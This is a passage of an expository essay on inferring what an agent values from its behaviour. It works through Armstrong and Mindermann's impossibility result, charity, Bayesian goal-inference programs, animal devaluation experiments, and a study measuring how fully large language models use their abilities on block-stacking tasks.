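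Suppose the student's whole policy is to visit when her mother offers a lift and to stay at home when she would have to arrange the trip herself. At least five explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | picks the highest reward | leaving her alone |
| Perfect anti-maximiser | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | picks the lowest reward | making her do the opposite |
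| Indifferent agent | 0 for everything | ignores rewards and produces the policy | nothing |
| Cares, but procrastinates | 1 for visiting, 0 for staying at home | picks the highest reward when she has a lift, the lowest when she doesn't | a lift every Saturday |
| Dislikes visiting | −1 for visiting, 0 for staying at home | picks the lowest reward when she has a lift, the highest when she doesn't | no more lifts |

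Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate. The fourth is what most people would say about her, and the fifth reverses both the values and the planner in the fourth. All five predict the same behaviour every Saturday, so watching her for another hundred Saturdays would not distinguish them, even though they differ completely on what would do her good.

Other ambiguities in inferring values are less serious. An observer who can't tell the overall scale of the student's values, as in exam week, can still tell which choices are best for her. If an agent is perfectly rational, watching it in more environments will narrow down what it wants, but this may not help if the agent could be irrational.

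Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to quantify this risk. A helper's regret is the reward it could have secured for someone minus the reward it did secure. If the helper knows nothing about the person's reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose a friend must either take the student to the care home or leave her at home, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the friend takes her and she hates it, the regret is 2, the worst possible. If the friend tosses a coin, the average reward is 0 and the average regret is 1, whichever she prefers, and no strategy can guarantee a lower regret.

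### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-maximiser looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not solve the problem here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for the student's policy is 1,000 bits long, and that the code for applying a planner to a reward function takes 20 bits. Applying the planner in any compatible pair to its reward function gives us the policy. So no compatible pair can be shorter than 980 bits, because adding the 20 bits of code would then give us a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits.

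The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum. For the indifferent agent, we use the policy as the planner and add a reward of zero. For the maximiser, we write a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, then add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-maximiser also needs two minus signs. If each construction adds about 20 bits to the policy, each pair comes to about 1,020 bits. The pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour, whatever that person values.

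Adding two minus signs also turns the explanation "cares, but procrastinates" into "dislikes visiting", so the two are almost equally long. Choosing the simpler explanation therefore can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

This argument assumes a programming language in which the constructions are short. Someone could invent a language that writes the true pair as "0" and needs millions of symbols for every other pair, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. But ordinary languages handle minus signs and comparisons easily. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would not help either, because one could use one degenerate explanation in half of all situations and another in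 the rest.

They also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they offer arguments rather than a proof. One argument concerns anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as an error has to include the size of the error in each case, which the policy doesn't contain. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways, and that some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, people have been interested in human rationality for thousands of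 years without finding a simple method for separating values from mistakes.

These arguments are plausible but not decisive. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on them, because simplicity could at best produce a near tie. Even if the true pair were as short as possible, it would be only about 40 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs in the example, and about as long as its own opposite.

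The same problem arises in physics. The history of the universe follows from laws of nature together with starting conditions, and the shortest program for that history doesn't mark where the laws end and the starting conditions begin. Physicists still manage to tell them apart, which suggests that they also rely on more than a preference for short descriptions. It doesn't suggest that such a preference would be enough to find out what someone values.

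### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Examples would be that people usually take something they like when they know it is on offer, and that nobody consistently chooses what they like least. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that a description of how things are does not imply how they ought to be without some further premise.

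They illustrate the need for such assumptions with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only a pair of tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to hold one, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, and calls to flatter him with a big win. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but her call is consistent with either.

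If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see what she values. She is pursuing money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half. She is pursuing Bob if the code estimates her chance from his manner and calls when that chance is *below* a half. This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to infer its values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post that states the result informally, describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing another. We could say that the machine values pressing the first button and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might. We could also say that it values pressing the second and the switch frees it to do so,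 like someone released from a tiresome social duty, or that the switch changes what it enjoys. Knowing everything about how the machine works does not let us choose between these descriptions.

A commenter on the post argued that none of these descriptions applies, which seems right. A retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and it has no preferences. The commenter suggested that a reward function truly describes an agent if the agent works by predicting the results of its actions and picking the one that scores highest. Alice's program compares chances of winning, so it has a reward function to find, but the button-presser does not. The post's author replied that many unexamined human values are more like the button-presser, since they shift under influences that we can't clearly classify as relevant or irrelevant. This is a fair warning that some questions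 about what a person values may have no answer, but it doesn't show that all of them lack one.

### Charity

Philosophers of language have faced a similar problem. Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and many combinations of meaning and belief fit the same observations. Under Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there.

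Daniel Dennett applied a related idea to behaviour in general. He held that we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational, attributing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and working out what it would then do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate warms.

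Charity plays the same role as a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-maximiser, who does everything wrong, and the indifferent agent, who wants nothing. But if charity only means assuming that people reason well, it favours the perfect maximiser, who reasons without fault. That explanation goes wrong in the values it assigns, since the student would care about visiting when her mother offers a lift and about staying at home when her mother doesn't, for no further reason. Charity therefore has to cover what people want as well as how they reason, as it does in Dennett's version.

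Davidson holds that charity is necessary, because if a creature's beliefs seemed mostly false, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, treat a normative assumption as an extra input that could be mistaken, and a helper that relied on a mistaken one could do great harm. Their assumptions can also include uncharitable details, such as the fact that people often put off things they care about.

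A student says she loves her grandmother's company but seldom visits. If her aunt assumes that the student's choices reflect what she values, the aunt will conclude that the student doesn't much care. If the aunt assumes that the student means what she says, she will conclude that the student cares but procrastinates. Both assumptions are charitable, so a general instruction to be charitable doesn't help the aunt choose between them. She needs to know how often sincere people put off visits.

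### What an excuse should cost

*Goal-directedness*, which explained the wasp's death in the trap by a false belief, also conjectures that we can fit any behaviour as closely as we like by making the world model, the goal, the limits on knowledge or the limits on reasoning complex enough, even while keeping the rest as simple as possible.

Suppose the aunt has kept a diary for fifty Saturdays, and her niece visited only on the seventh and the thirty-first.

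| What becomes complex | An explanation that fits the diary | Support for this part |
|---|---|---|
| World model | She wants to visit, but believes that the home admits her only on those two dates | conjecture only |
| Goal | She wants to visit on those two dates and to be at home on all the others | the post credits a general proof to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher |
| Knowledge | She wants to visit, but on 48 Saturdays some fact she needed escaped her | conjecture only |
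| Reasoning | She wants to visit, but made a mistake in her planning on 48 Saturdays | Armstrong's argument "more or less" shows it |

By its own account, the post doesn't state the two unproved parts precisely enough to be proved. They are easy to believe, though, because in each row of the table the diary is copied into a different part of the student's mind. According to the post, all four explanations are probably about equally complex. The post also describes a risk in adding detail about how an agent reasons. The detail need not have much to do with the goal, so the predictions can end up depending entirely on the detail.

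The claim that the student loves her grandmother's company would lose its meaning if we found a new excuse for every Saturday she missed, as with the ever-growing list of conditions in the first section. The opposite claim has the same problem, because someone determined to believe that she doesn't care can explain every visit by the cake, or by a wish to impress her mother.

The remedy, as with the wasp's false belief, is to count the information each excuse adds to an explanation. Suppose the student stayed at home on all fifty Saturdays, and that there are eight common excuses, such as a headache or a missed bus. Naming one of eight takes three bits, so a separate excuse for every Saturday takes 150. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's initial probability for each bit, so this explanation starts with a negligible probability. A single lasting excuse,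 such as that she puts off any trip she has to arrange herself, takes only three bits. If "she cares" and "she doesn't care" are otherwise equally likely at the outset, adding this excuse makes "she cares" eight times less likely.

One good prediction can make up for a handicap of that size. Suppose the student's mother now offers her a lift for the first time. Say there is an 80 per cent chance that she will accept if she cares but puts off arranging trips, and a 5 per cent chance if she doesn't care. If she accepts, the odds that she cares rise sixteenfold, from 1:8 to 2:1. Her acceptance doesn't support the list of fifty excuses, because the list doesn't cover the fifty-first Saturday.

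Penalising explanations that rely on excuses does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and in that case comparing complexity helps little. The aunt has only a diary. The procrastinator and the granddaughter who doesn't care have different policies, but they produce the same diary until someone offers a lift. Most everyday disagreements about what people value are of this kind, and we can settle them by comparing the complexity and predictions of the explanations. We can't use the same comparison to distinguish the procrastinator from a student who dislikes visits and does what she likes least whenever she has a lift. We need a normative assumption to rule out that student.

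An observer can sometimes avoid making excuses for an agent's apparent mistakes by changing her own view of the situation. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of someone who watches Shallow Green, the weak chess player, through many baffling matches and then realises that it is an expert at a slightly different game, in which the two knights are not interchangeable. She then no longer has to explain dozens of blunders.

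### The noodle shop

An observer can learn a good deal from behaviour once she makes definite assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a stranger likes noodles, and then sees him walk past an open noodle shop. Someone who likes noodles and knows the shop is open walks past only 10 per cent of the time. Someone who likes noodles but doesn't know it is open walks past 90 per cent of the time, and so does anyone who doesn't like noodles.

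If the passer-by is as likely as not to know, a fan has a 50 per cent chance of walking past. The chance that she is a fan and walks past is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance that she isn't a fan and walks past is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. So once the observer has seen her walk past:

*chance that she is a fan* = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36) = 0.45

| Does she know that the shop is open? | Chance that a fan walks past | Chance that she is a fan, once she has |
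|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 10% | 14% |
| As likely as not | 50% | 45% |
| Certainly not | 90% | 60% |

The same walk nearly rules out that the passer-by likes noodles in the first row and is no evidence either way in the last. In the middle row, the observer also learns about the excuse, because if the passer-by does like noodles, there is now a 90 per cent chance that she didn't know.

Suppose she walks past ten days in a row. If each day there is a fresh 50 per cent chance that she knows, the chance that she is a fan falls to about 0.4 per cent. But if she either knows throughout or never finds out, it falls only to 43 per cent, and another thousand days would not lower it further. Repeated inaction is strong evidence against a value when the impediment comes and goes, but weak evidence when it may be permanent.

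The calculation also assumes that people who like noodles tend to go in. Suppose the observer instead thinks it equally likely that the passer-by is contrary, and walks past 90 per cent of the time if she is a fan and 10 per cent if she isn't. Fans and others then each have a 50 per cent chance of walking past, even if the passer-by certainly knows that the shop is open. Seeing her walk past therefore leaves the observer's estimate that she is a fan at 60 per cent, which is a simple example of Armstrong and Mindermann's first result.

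### Ignorant and tempted agents

Researchers have built programs that make this kind of inference over many possible impediments at once. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote one for an agent that walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. It considers many possible agents, each with its own liking for each restaurant, beliefs about which are open, level of random error and rate of hyperbolic discounting. Some of the agents don't foresee that they will give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues call these naive, and call agents who do foresee it sophisticated. For each possible agent, the program works out how likely the observed walk would be and then applies Bayes' rule:

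*P(agent | walk)* ∝ *P(walk | agent)* × *P(agent)*

The normative assumption lies in how an agent chooses. The chance of an action rises with its expected benefit, as the agent sees it:

*P(action)* ∝ *e*^(*α* × *expected utility*)

When *α* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as *α* grows, it gets closer to always picking what looks best to it. No value of *α* produces an agent that always picks what looks worst to it.

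In one walk, the agent sets out along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. The program infers that the agent either makes a lot of random errors or is naive. If it is naive, it must like the café more than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out that way, but not so much more that it could resist them. In another walk, the agent takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, perhaps to avoid temptation. But if a noodle shop on that route is closed, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

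Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks. One group of 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it choose the café before. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Two smaller groups, of 31 and 40 people, didn't know what the agent believed. The three kinds of explanation they offered most often were the three that the program rated highest, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

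In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café. Fifty-four per cent concluded that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 0.59. A version of the program that left out temptation concluded that the agent preferred donuts. The 54 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't show that most people would conclude that the agent preferred the café. But it suggests that people don't simply count choices, since almost everyone would then have said donuts.

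### Agents that plan badly

An agent can also fail because it doesn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that search for a plan up to a limit, carry out the part they have found, and then plan again. The program that infers their goals keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As an agent moves, the program extends the guesses and drops those that no longer fit its actions.

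The program was tested on a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses one on the wrong door may lock itself out for good. Eight people watched ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. The correlation was 0.51 for an older method, which assumes that agents know the best route to every goal and only make random slips along it. On one route, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. The older method still favoured the yellow gem, because it readily treats steps that cancel each other out as slips.

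Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake. An agent may temporarily mix up its goal, as when someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks builds "paer", or it may slip, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place. The researchers showed one group 16 routes through the maze and another a selection from 16 block-building sequences. The program's judgements correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 for the maze (18 people) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 people).

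On one route in the maze, the agent wants the red gem but opens the first door to it without collecting the keys it will need for the second, so it can no longer reach the gem. People and the new program both inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door. At that moment, the older method's estimate shifted away from the red gem and towards the yellow one, which was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. In effect, the method treated the agent's failure to get the red gem as evidence that the agent didn't want it. With the blocks, the same method rated "reap" a more likely goal than "pear" when the blocks spelled "paer", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from there.

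When slips were the only mistakes in the maze, the new program did slightly worse than methods that allowed only for slips. Alanqary and colleagues chose the program's settings to match the human judgements as closely as possible, though other settings mostly gave a similar ranking. The people making those judgements noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent of those with the blocks, but correctly identified slips with the blocks only 20 per cent of the time. It seems that people can work out someone's goal despite a mistake without being able to say what the mistake was.

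A program that agrees with human judgement can still be wrong, because if people share normative assumptions, a program that copies those assumptions will also copy any errors in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer better evidence, because they also ran their program on the moves of five people whose goals they knew. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of mazes, compared with a third for guessing, and in 73 per cent of block puzzles, compared with a fifth for guessing. But the program chose from a list of three gems or five words, and it assumed that everyone was trying to get one of them. The aunt has no such list, and she can't assume that her niece is trying, because that is what she wants to find out.

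### How much beliefs matter

Allowing for false beliefs makes little difference to an observer's average accuracy if false beliefs are rare. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for, when the agent may wrongly think that a few are closed. The program predicted the right goal almost as often without the part that tracked the agent's beliefs, but did much worse without the part that tracked its preferences, especially early in a journey. The paper's explanation is that agents believed at most five places were closed, so beliefs affected only a small share of the possible goals. An average like this can hide the cases where a false belief keeps an agent from acting on a value. If an agent loves one place and wrongly thinks it is closed, an observer who ignores beliefs will conclude that the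 agent doesn't care for it, even if she is accurate about everyone else.

Knowing exactly what an agent wants is not enough either. Bellot and colleagues assume that observers know what an AI system is trying to maximise, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where they observe it. They then ask what the observers can conclude about a new setting.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. It then meets patients who take a separate drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that agree on everything anyone has observed. In one model, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent.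 In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. Observers can't tell which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. Choosing the worse one would be no reason to think it had stopped trying to improve its patients' health.

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when observers can rule out at least one decision. Roughly, they are more likely to manage this if the new condition was already common among the cases they observed. Similarly, the aunt can infer a good deal from the diary about what her niece would do with a lift next Saturday if her niece has often had one before, but very little if she has never had one.

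Some situations reveal little about an agent because it never has to act on what it values or believes. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect success at inferring agents' motivations from their movements, but less than 50 per cent success at inferring their wider belief systems. It notes that an agent in such a task can behave neutrally forever. It suggests asking agents to explain their choices, or placing them among rivals and partners so that staying neutral puts them at a disadvantage. The aunt could likewise ask her niece why she stays at home. But the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and to use it the aunt has to assume something about how honest and self-aware her niece is.

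## Testing for a goal by removing the impediments

Besides keeping a diary, the aunt can tell her niece the visiting hours, lend her a car, give her time to plan, or pick a Saturday with no exams coming up, and see whether she visits. If the niece cares and the lack of one of these was all that stopped her, she should go, but if she doesn't care, she should stay home as before.

An experiment like this still requires a normative assumption, here that the niece tends to choose what she likes when nothing stops her. Given that assumption, one Saturday's experiment may be more informative than years of watching, because it creates a situation in which a niece who cares would act differently from one who doesn't.

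The aunt should choose what to supply based on which impediment she suspects. Time to think, for example, helps with failures of planning, so giving Shallow Green, the weak chess player, more time would show whether it overlooks traps or wants to lose.

Lifting an impediment can also give the niece some other reason to go, so each experiment needs a check.

| Suspected impediment | What the aunt supplies | Another reason her niece might go | Check |
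|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | the visiting hours | she thinks her aunt expects a visit | leave a leaflet where she will find it |
| Missing means | a car for the day | she likes driving | see whether she drives somewhere else instead |
| Poor planning | half an hour on Thursday to plan Saturday | she has promised her aunt a visit | let her plan alone |
| A stronger rival | a Saturday after the exams | she is bored | offer another outing on the same day |

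### Two impediments at once

Suppose the student has no car. She also doesn't know the visiting hours, so she thinks she has a one in five chance of getting in. As in the first section, a visit is worth 3 to her and an afternoon's rest is worth 1.

| | No car | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the hours | can't visit, so she rests | a trip is worth 0.6, so she rests |
| Knows the hours | can't visit, so she rests | a trip is worth 3, so she visits |

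If the student's aunt lends her a car one Saturday, takes it back, and tells her the hours the following week, the student stays at home both times. The aunt may conclude that her niece doesn't care, although she removed the two impediments at different times and never both at once. If the aunt had told her the hours first, the student would have remembered them when she got the car, and would have gone.

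Five possible impediments, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and removing them one at a time tests only five of these. A better plan is to remove all five together and, if the student visits, put each one back on its own to see which are enough to stop her, which takes six tests in total. However, a person who has learned the visiting hours can't unlearn them, so experimenters often have to compare different groups of people. With a computer program, they can start every test from the same state.

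How much the aunt can learn from a failed test depends on which impediments remain. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her niece cares and that she doesn't, and that with every impediment gone, a niece who cares would visit 80 per cent of the time and one who doesn't 5 per cent. If the niece then stays at home, the chance that she cares falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. But if a second impediment remains, a niece who cares may be no more likely to visit than one who doesn't, in which case the chance stays at 50 per cent. The aunt may also have overlooked an impediment, such as a dread of hospitals, so even when she thinks she has removed them all, a failed test doesn't prove that her niece doesn't care.

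### Paying for a visit

The aunt could pay the student for each visit instead of removing an impediment. Suppose the payment is worth 2 to the student and she puts weight *w* on her grandmother's company. A visit is then worth *w* + 2, which is more than an afternoon's rest even if *w* is 0. The payment gives her the goal of being at the care home on Saturday whether or not she values her grandmother's company, so her visit is no evidence that she cares.

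A smaller payment can be more informative. If the payment is worth *p*, the niece visits when *w* + *p* is greater than 1. A student with a weight of 0.4 needs a payment worth more than 0.6, while one who doesn't care needs more than 1. By finding the smallest payment that works, the aunt could detect a value too weak to make her niece visit without one.

The test assumes that the payment doesn't change the value itself. A student may grow fond of her grandmother's company over three months of paid visits. If she keeps visiting when the money stops, she probably cares now, but her aunt can't be sure that she cared before. The speed of the change helps to tell, since affection usually takes time to grow. If the student becomes a devoted visitor on the first Saturday she has a car, she probably cared already, unless there was a fink, such as a grandmother who can win her over with one telephone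 call.

### Rats that already knew the maze

The psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik used a sudden change in behaviour this way in 1930. They put rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary, the third group did as well as the first on day 12.

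These rats found the food at the end of their run on day 11, so day 12 was their first chance to act on the discovery. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward but hadn't used the knowledge until they had a reason to. Tolman called this latent learning. Leaving the maze may itself have rewarded the rats on the days without food. That would weaken the claim that animals can learn without reward, but the rats would still have known more than their earlier runs showed.

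The food revealed that the rats already knew the maze, not that they already had the goal of reaching the box. They presumably valued food all along, but before day 11 they had no reason to expect any in the goal box. The food gave them the goal of getting there quickly, and so a reason to use what they knew. It would have been wrong to conclude from their sudden improvement that they had always wanted to reach the box. Similarly, if the aunt pays her niece to visit and the niece drives straight there by the back roads, the niece already knew the way but may not have wanted to go before.

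### Making the outcome worthless

Another experiment on rats tests for a goal more directly. The experimenters make the action's reward less desirable and see whether the rat stops, instead of adding an incentive and waiting for an action to appear.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received another type of food that didn't depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.

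Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because the controls had also been ill and acquired an aversion. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The food had to be withheld during the test because otherwise the rats could have learned to stop pressing from each unpleasant mouthful. Without the food, they had to combine what they knew about pressing with a dislike they had acquired elsewhere. This suggests that they had been pressing to get the food.

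Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes how rats with enough practice can keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it. Their pressing has become a habit, which a cue triggers without the goal in mind. An observer who assumed that every action serves a current goal would wrongly conclude that these rats still wanted the food.

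Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. When a lever is available throughout long sessions, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit. But when rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, they were still pressing to get the food, rather than out of habit, after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. About half of those tones brought no food. When every tone brought food, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

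Bouton reports that after an animal's action has become a habit, a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make the action depend on its goal again. He concludes that habit inhibits goal-direction without erasing it, contrary to a recent mathematical model in which habit replaces it. If he is right, a habit can hide a goal-directed tendency that the animal still has.

Researchers still use the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse filled up on one flavour of a nutritional drink for 45 minutes before a session at the lever. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they usually worked for than after filling up on a different one. Because fullness wears off, the researchers could test every mouse in both conditions and compare its results.

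Suppose a student drives to a care home every Saturday to visit her grandmother. One weekend her grandmother is staying with a cousin. The student knows this, but she sets out as usual and remembers only when she reaches the car park. She made that trip out of habit. She may still love her grandmother's company, but her regular Saturday drives are weaker evidence of it than they seemed.

### When a change in value does not show

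A devaluation test can also fail to detect a change in what an animal values. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports that rats with an aversion to their reward pressed the lever as much as other rats when no food came, but visited the food tray less. The tray visits revealed an aversion that an experimenter recording only lever presses would have missed.

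Distance from the reward also matters. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned them sugar water, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

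The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, every rat received the injection immediately after the session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. The rats that tasted it again cut back on the first action too.

Balleine and a colleague had earlier proposed that a rat has to taste the food again to discover its new dislike. Until then, the dislike affects actions close to the reward but not those further away. In this respect the rats resemble an agent that doesn't know its own values.

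Not all the evidence supports this. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed a lever or pulled a chain less after the food had been paired with illness just once, even though they hadn't tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues point out that rats in Rescorla's apparatus could reach the food without pushing open a panel, so pressing and pulling were closer to the reward. Either way, an observer should look at several of an agent's actions, including those nearest to the outcome. If the student no longer likes visiting, she may still check the bus times on Friday but hesitate at the care home door.

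### Measuring how fully an agent uses its abilities

A devaluation test can show that an agent acts for a goal, but not how hard it tries. Psychologists use other tests to measure persistence in people. In a progress ratio task, each reward takes more work than the last, and the experimenter records when the person gives up. In the anagram persistence test, some of the anagrams have no solution. But a person who gives up early may be bad at anagrams rather than uninterested, so a fair measure has to allow for ability.

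Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that does this. They compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

*goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)*

All three quantities are average scores on a task. "Random" is the score of an agent that chooses its actions by chance. A result of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A result above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

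Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 5.5 cm high. A pair picked at random makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 18 cm. The model can't see the heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with some error each time. If its towers average 16.5 cm, and it could reliably find the best pair by measuring carefully, it scores:

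(16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5

Suppose instead that the model is poor at combining measurements, so that even its best efforts would average only 17 cm. The same towers now give it a higher score:

(16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75

The model has built equally good towers in both cases, but in the second it has made fuller use of what it can do.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the achievable score by testing the abilities separately. They asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made similar-sized errors when judging each block's height and built a tower from the two blocks that seemed tallest. The achievable score was the average height of the simulated towers.

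The experiment had four main tasks. The first was the two-block tower. In the second, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide all of them into two towers so that the shorter tower was as tall as possible. In the third, it also had to build those towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined all of these, and the model had to measure the blocks first.

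The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks (three, four or five). Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

The models held back most clearly when measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One run gives another example of the knowing-doing gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each of them several times, and then went ahead without doing so. As a result, it built a poor pair of towers.

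The scores measure something different from success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to decide what to build, so their scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on the task that included deciding what to build, though they didn't do it perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable trait.

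To check whether the models fell short because a long task is harder to keep track of, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation can't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

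The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". It built slightly better towers after the first message and worse ones after the second, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its abilities would allow. The encouragement may work the same way as a payment, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had a hidden interest in tall towers.

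### What a low score leaves open

The researchers also estimate the achievable score from the model's behaviour. If a model that could manage 18 cm also measures carelessly when it has only one block to measure, they may conclude that it could manage only 17. In the example above, its goal-directedness score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 because it made too little effort in both tests. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. That is plausible, but some agents may find a large task more interesting.

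A low score may also reflect poor planning if a model doesn't see how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers read the models' working and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

The model may also have goals that the task doesn't mention. Companies train their models to be helpful, and may also train them to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be trying to finish quickly, just as a student who revises on Saturday is trying to get good results. The measure takes into account what an agent can do, so it can help rule out inability, but it can't show whether the model planned badly or put another goal first. To find out, the researchers could tell the model that there is no hurry, or make extra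 measurements take no time, and see whether it measures more.

The score measures how fully the model pursued a goal the researchers assigned it, so even a perfect score would not show that the model cares about towers.

### Looking inside a model

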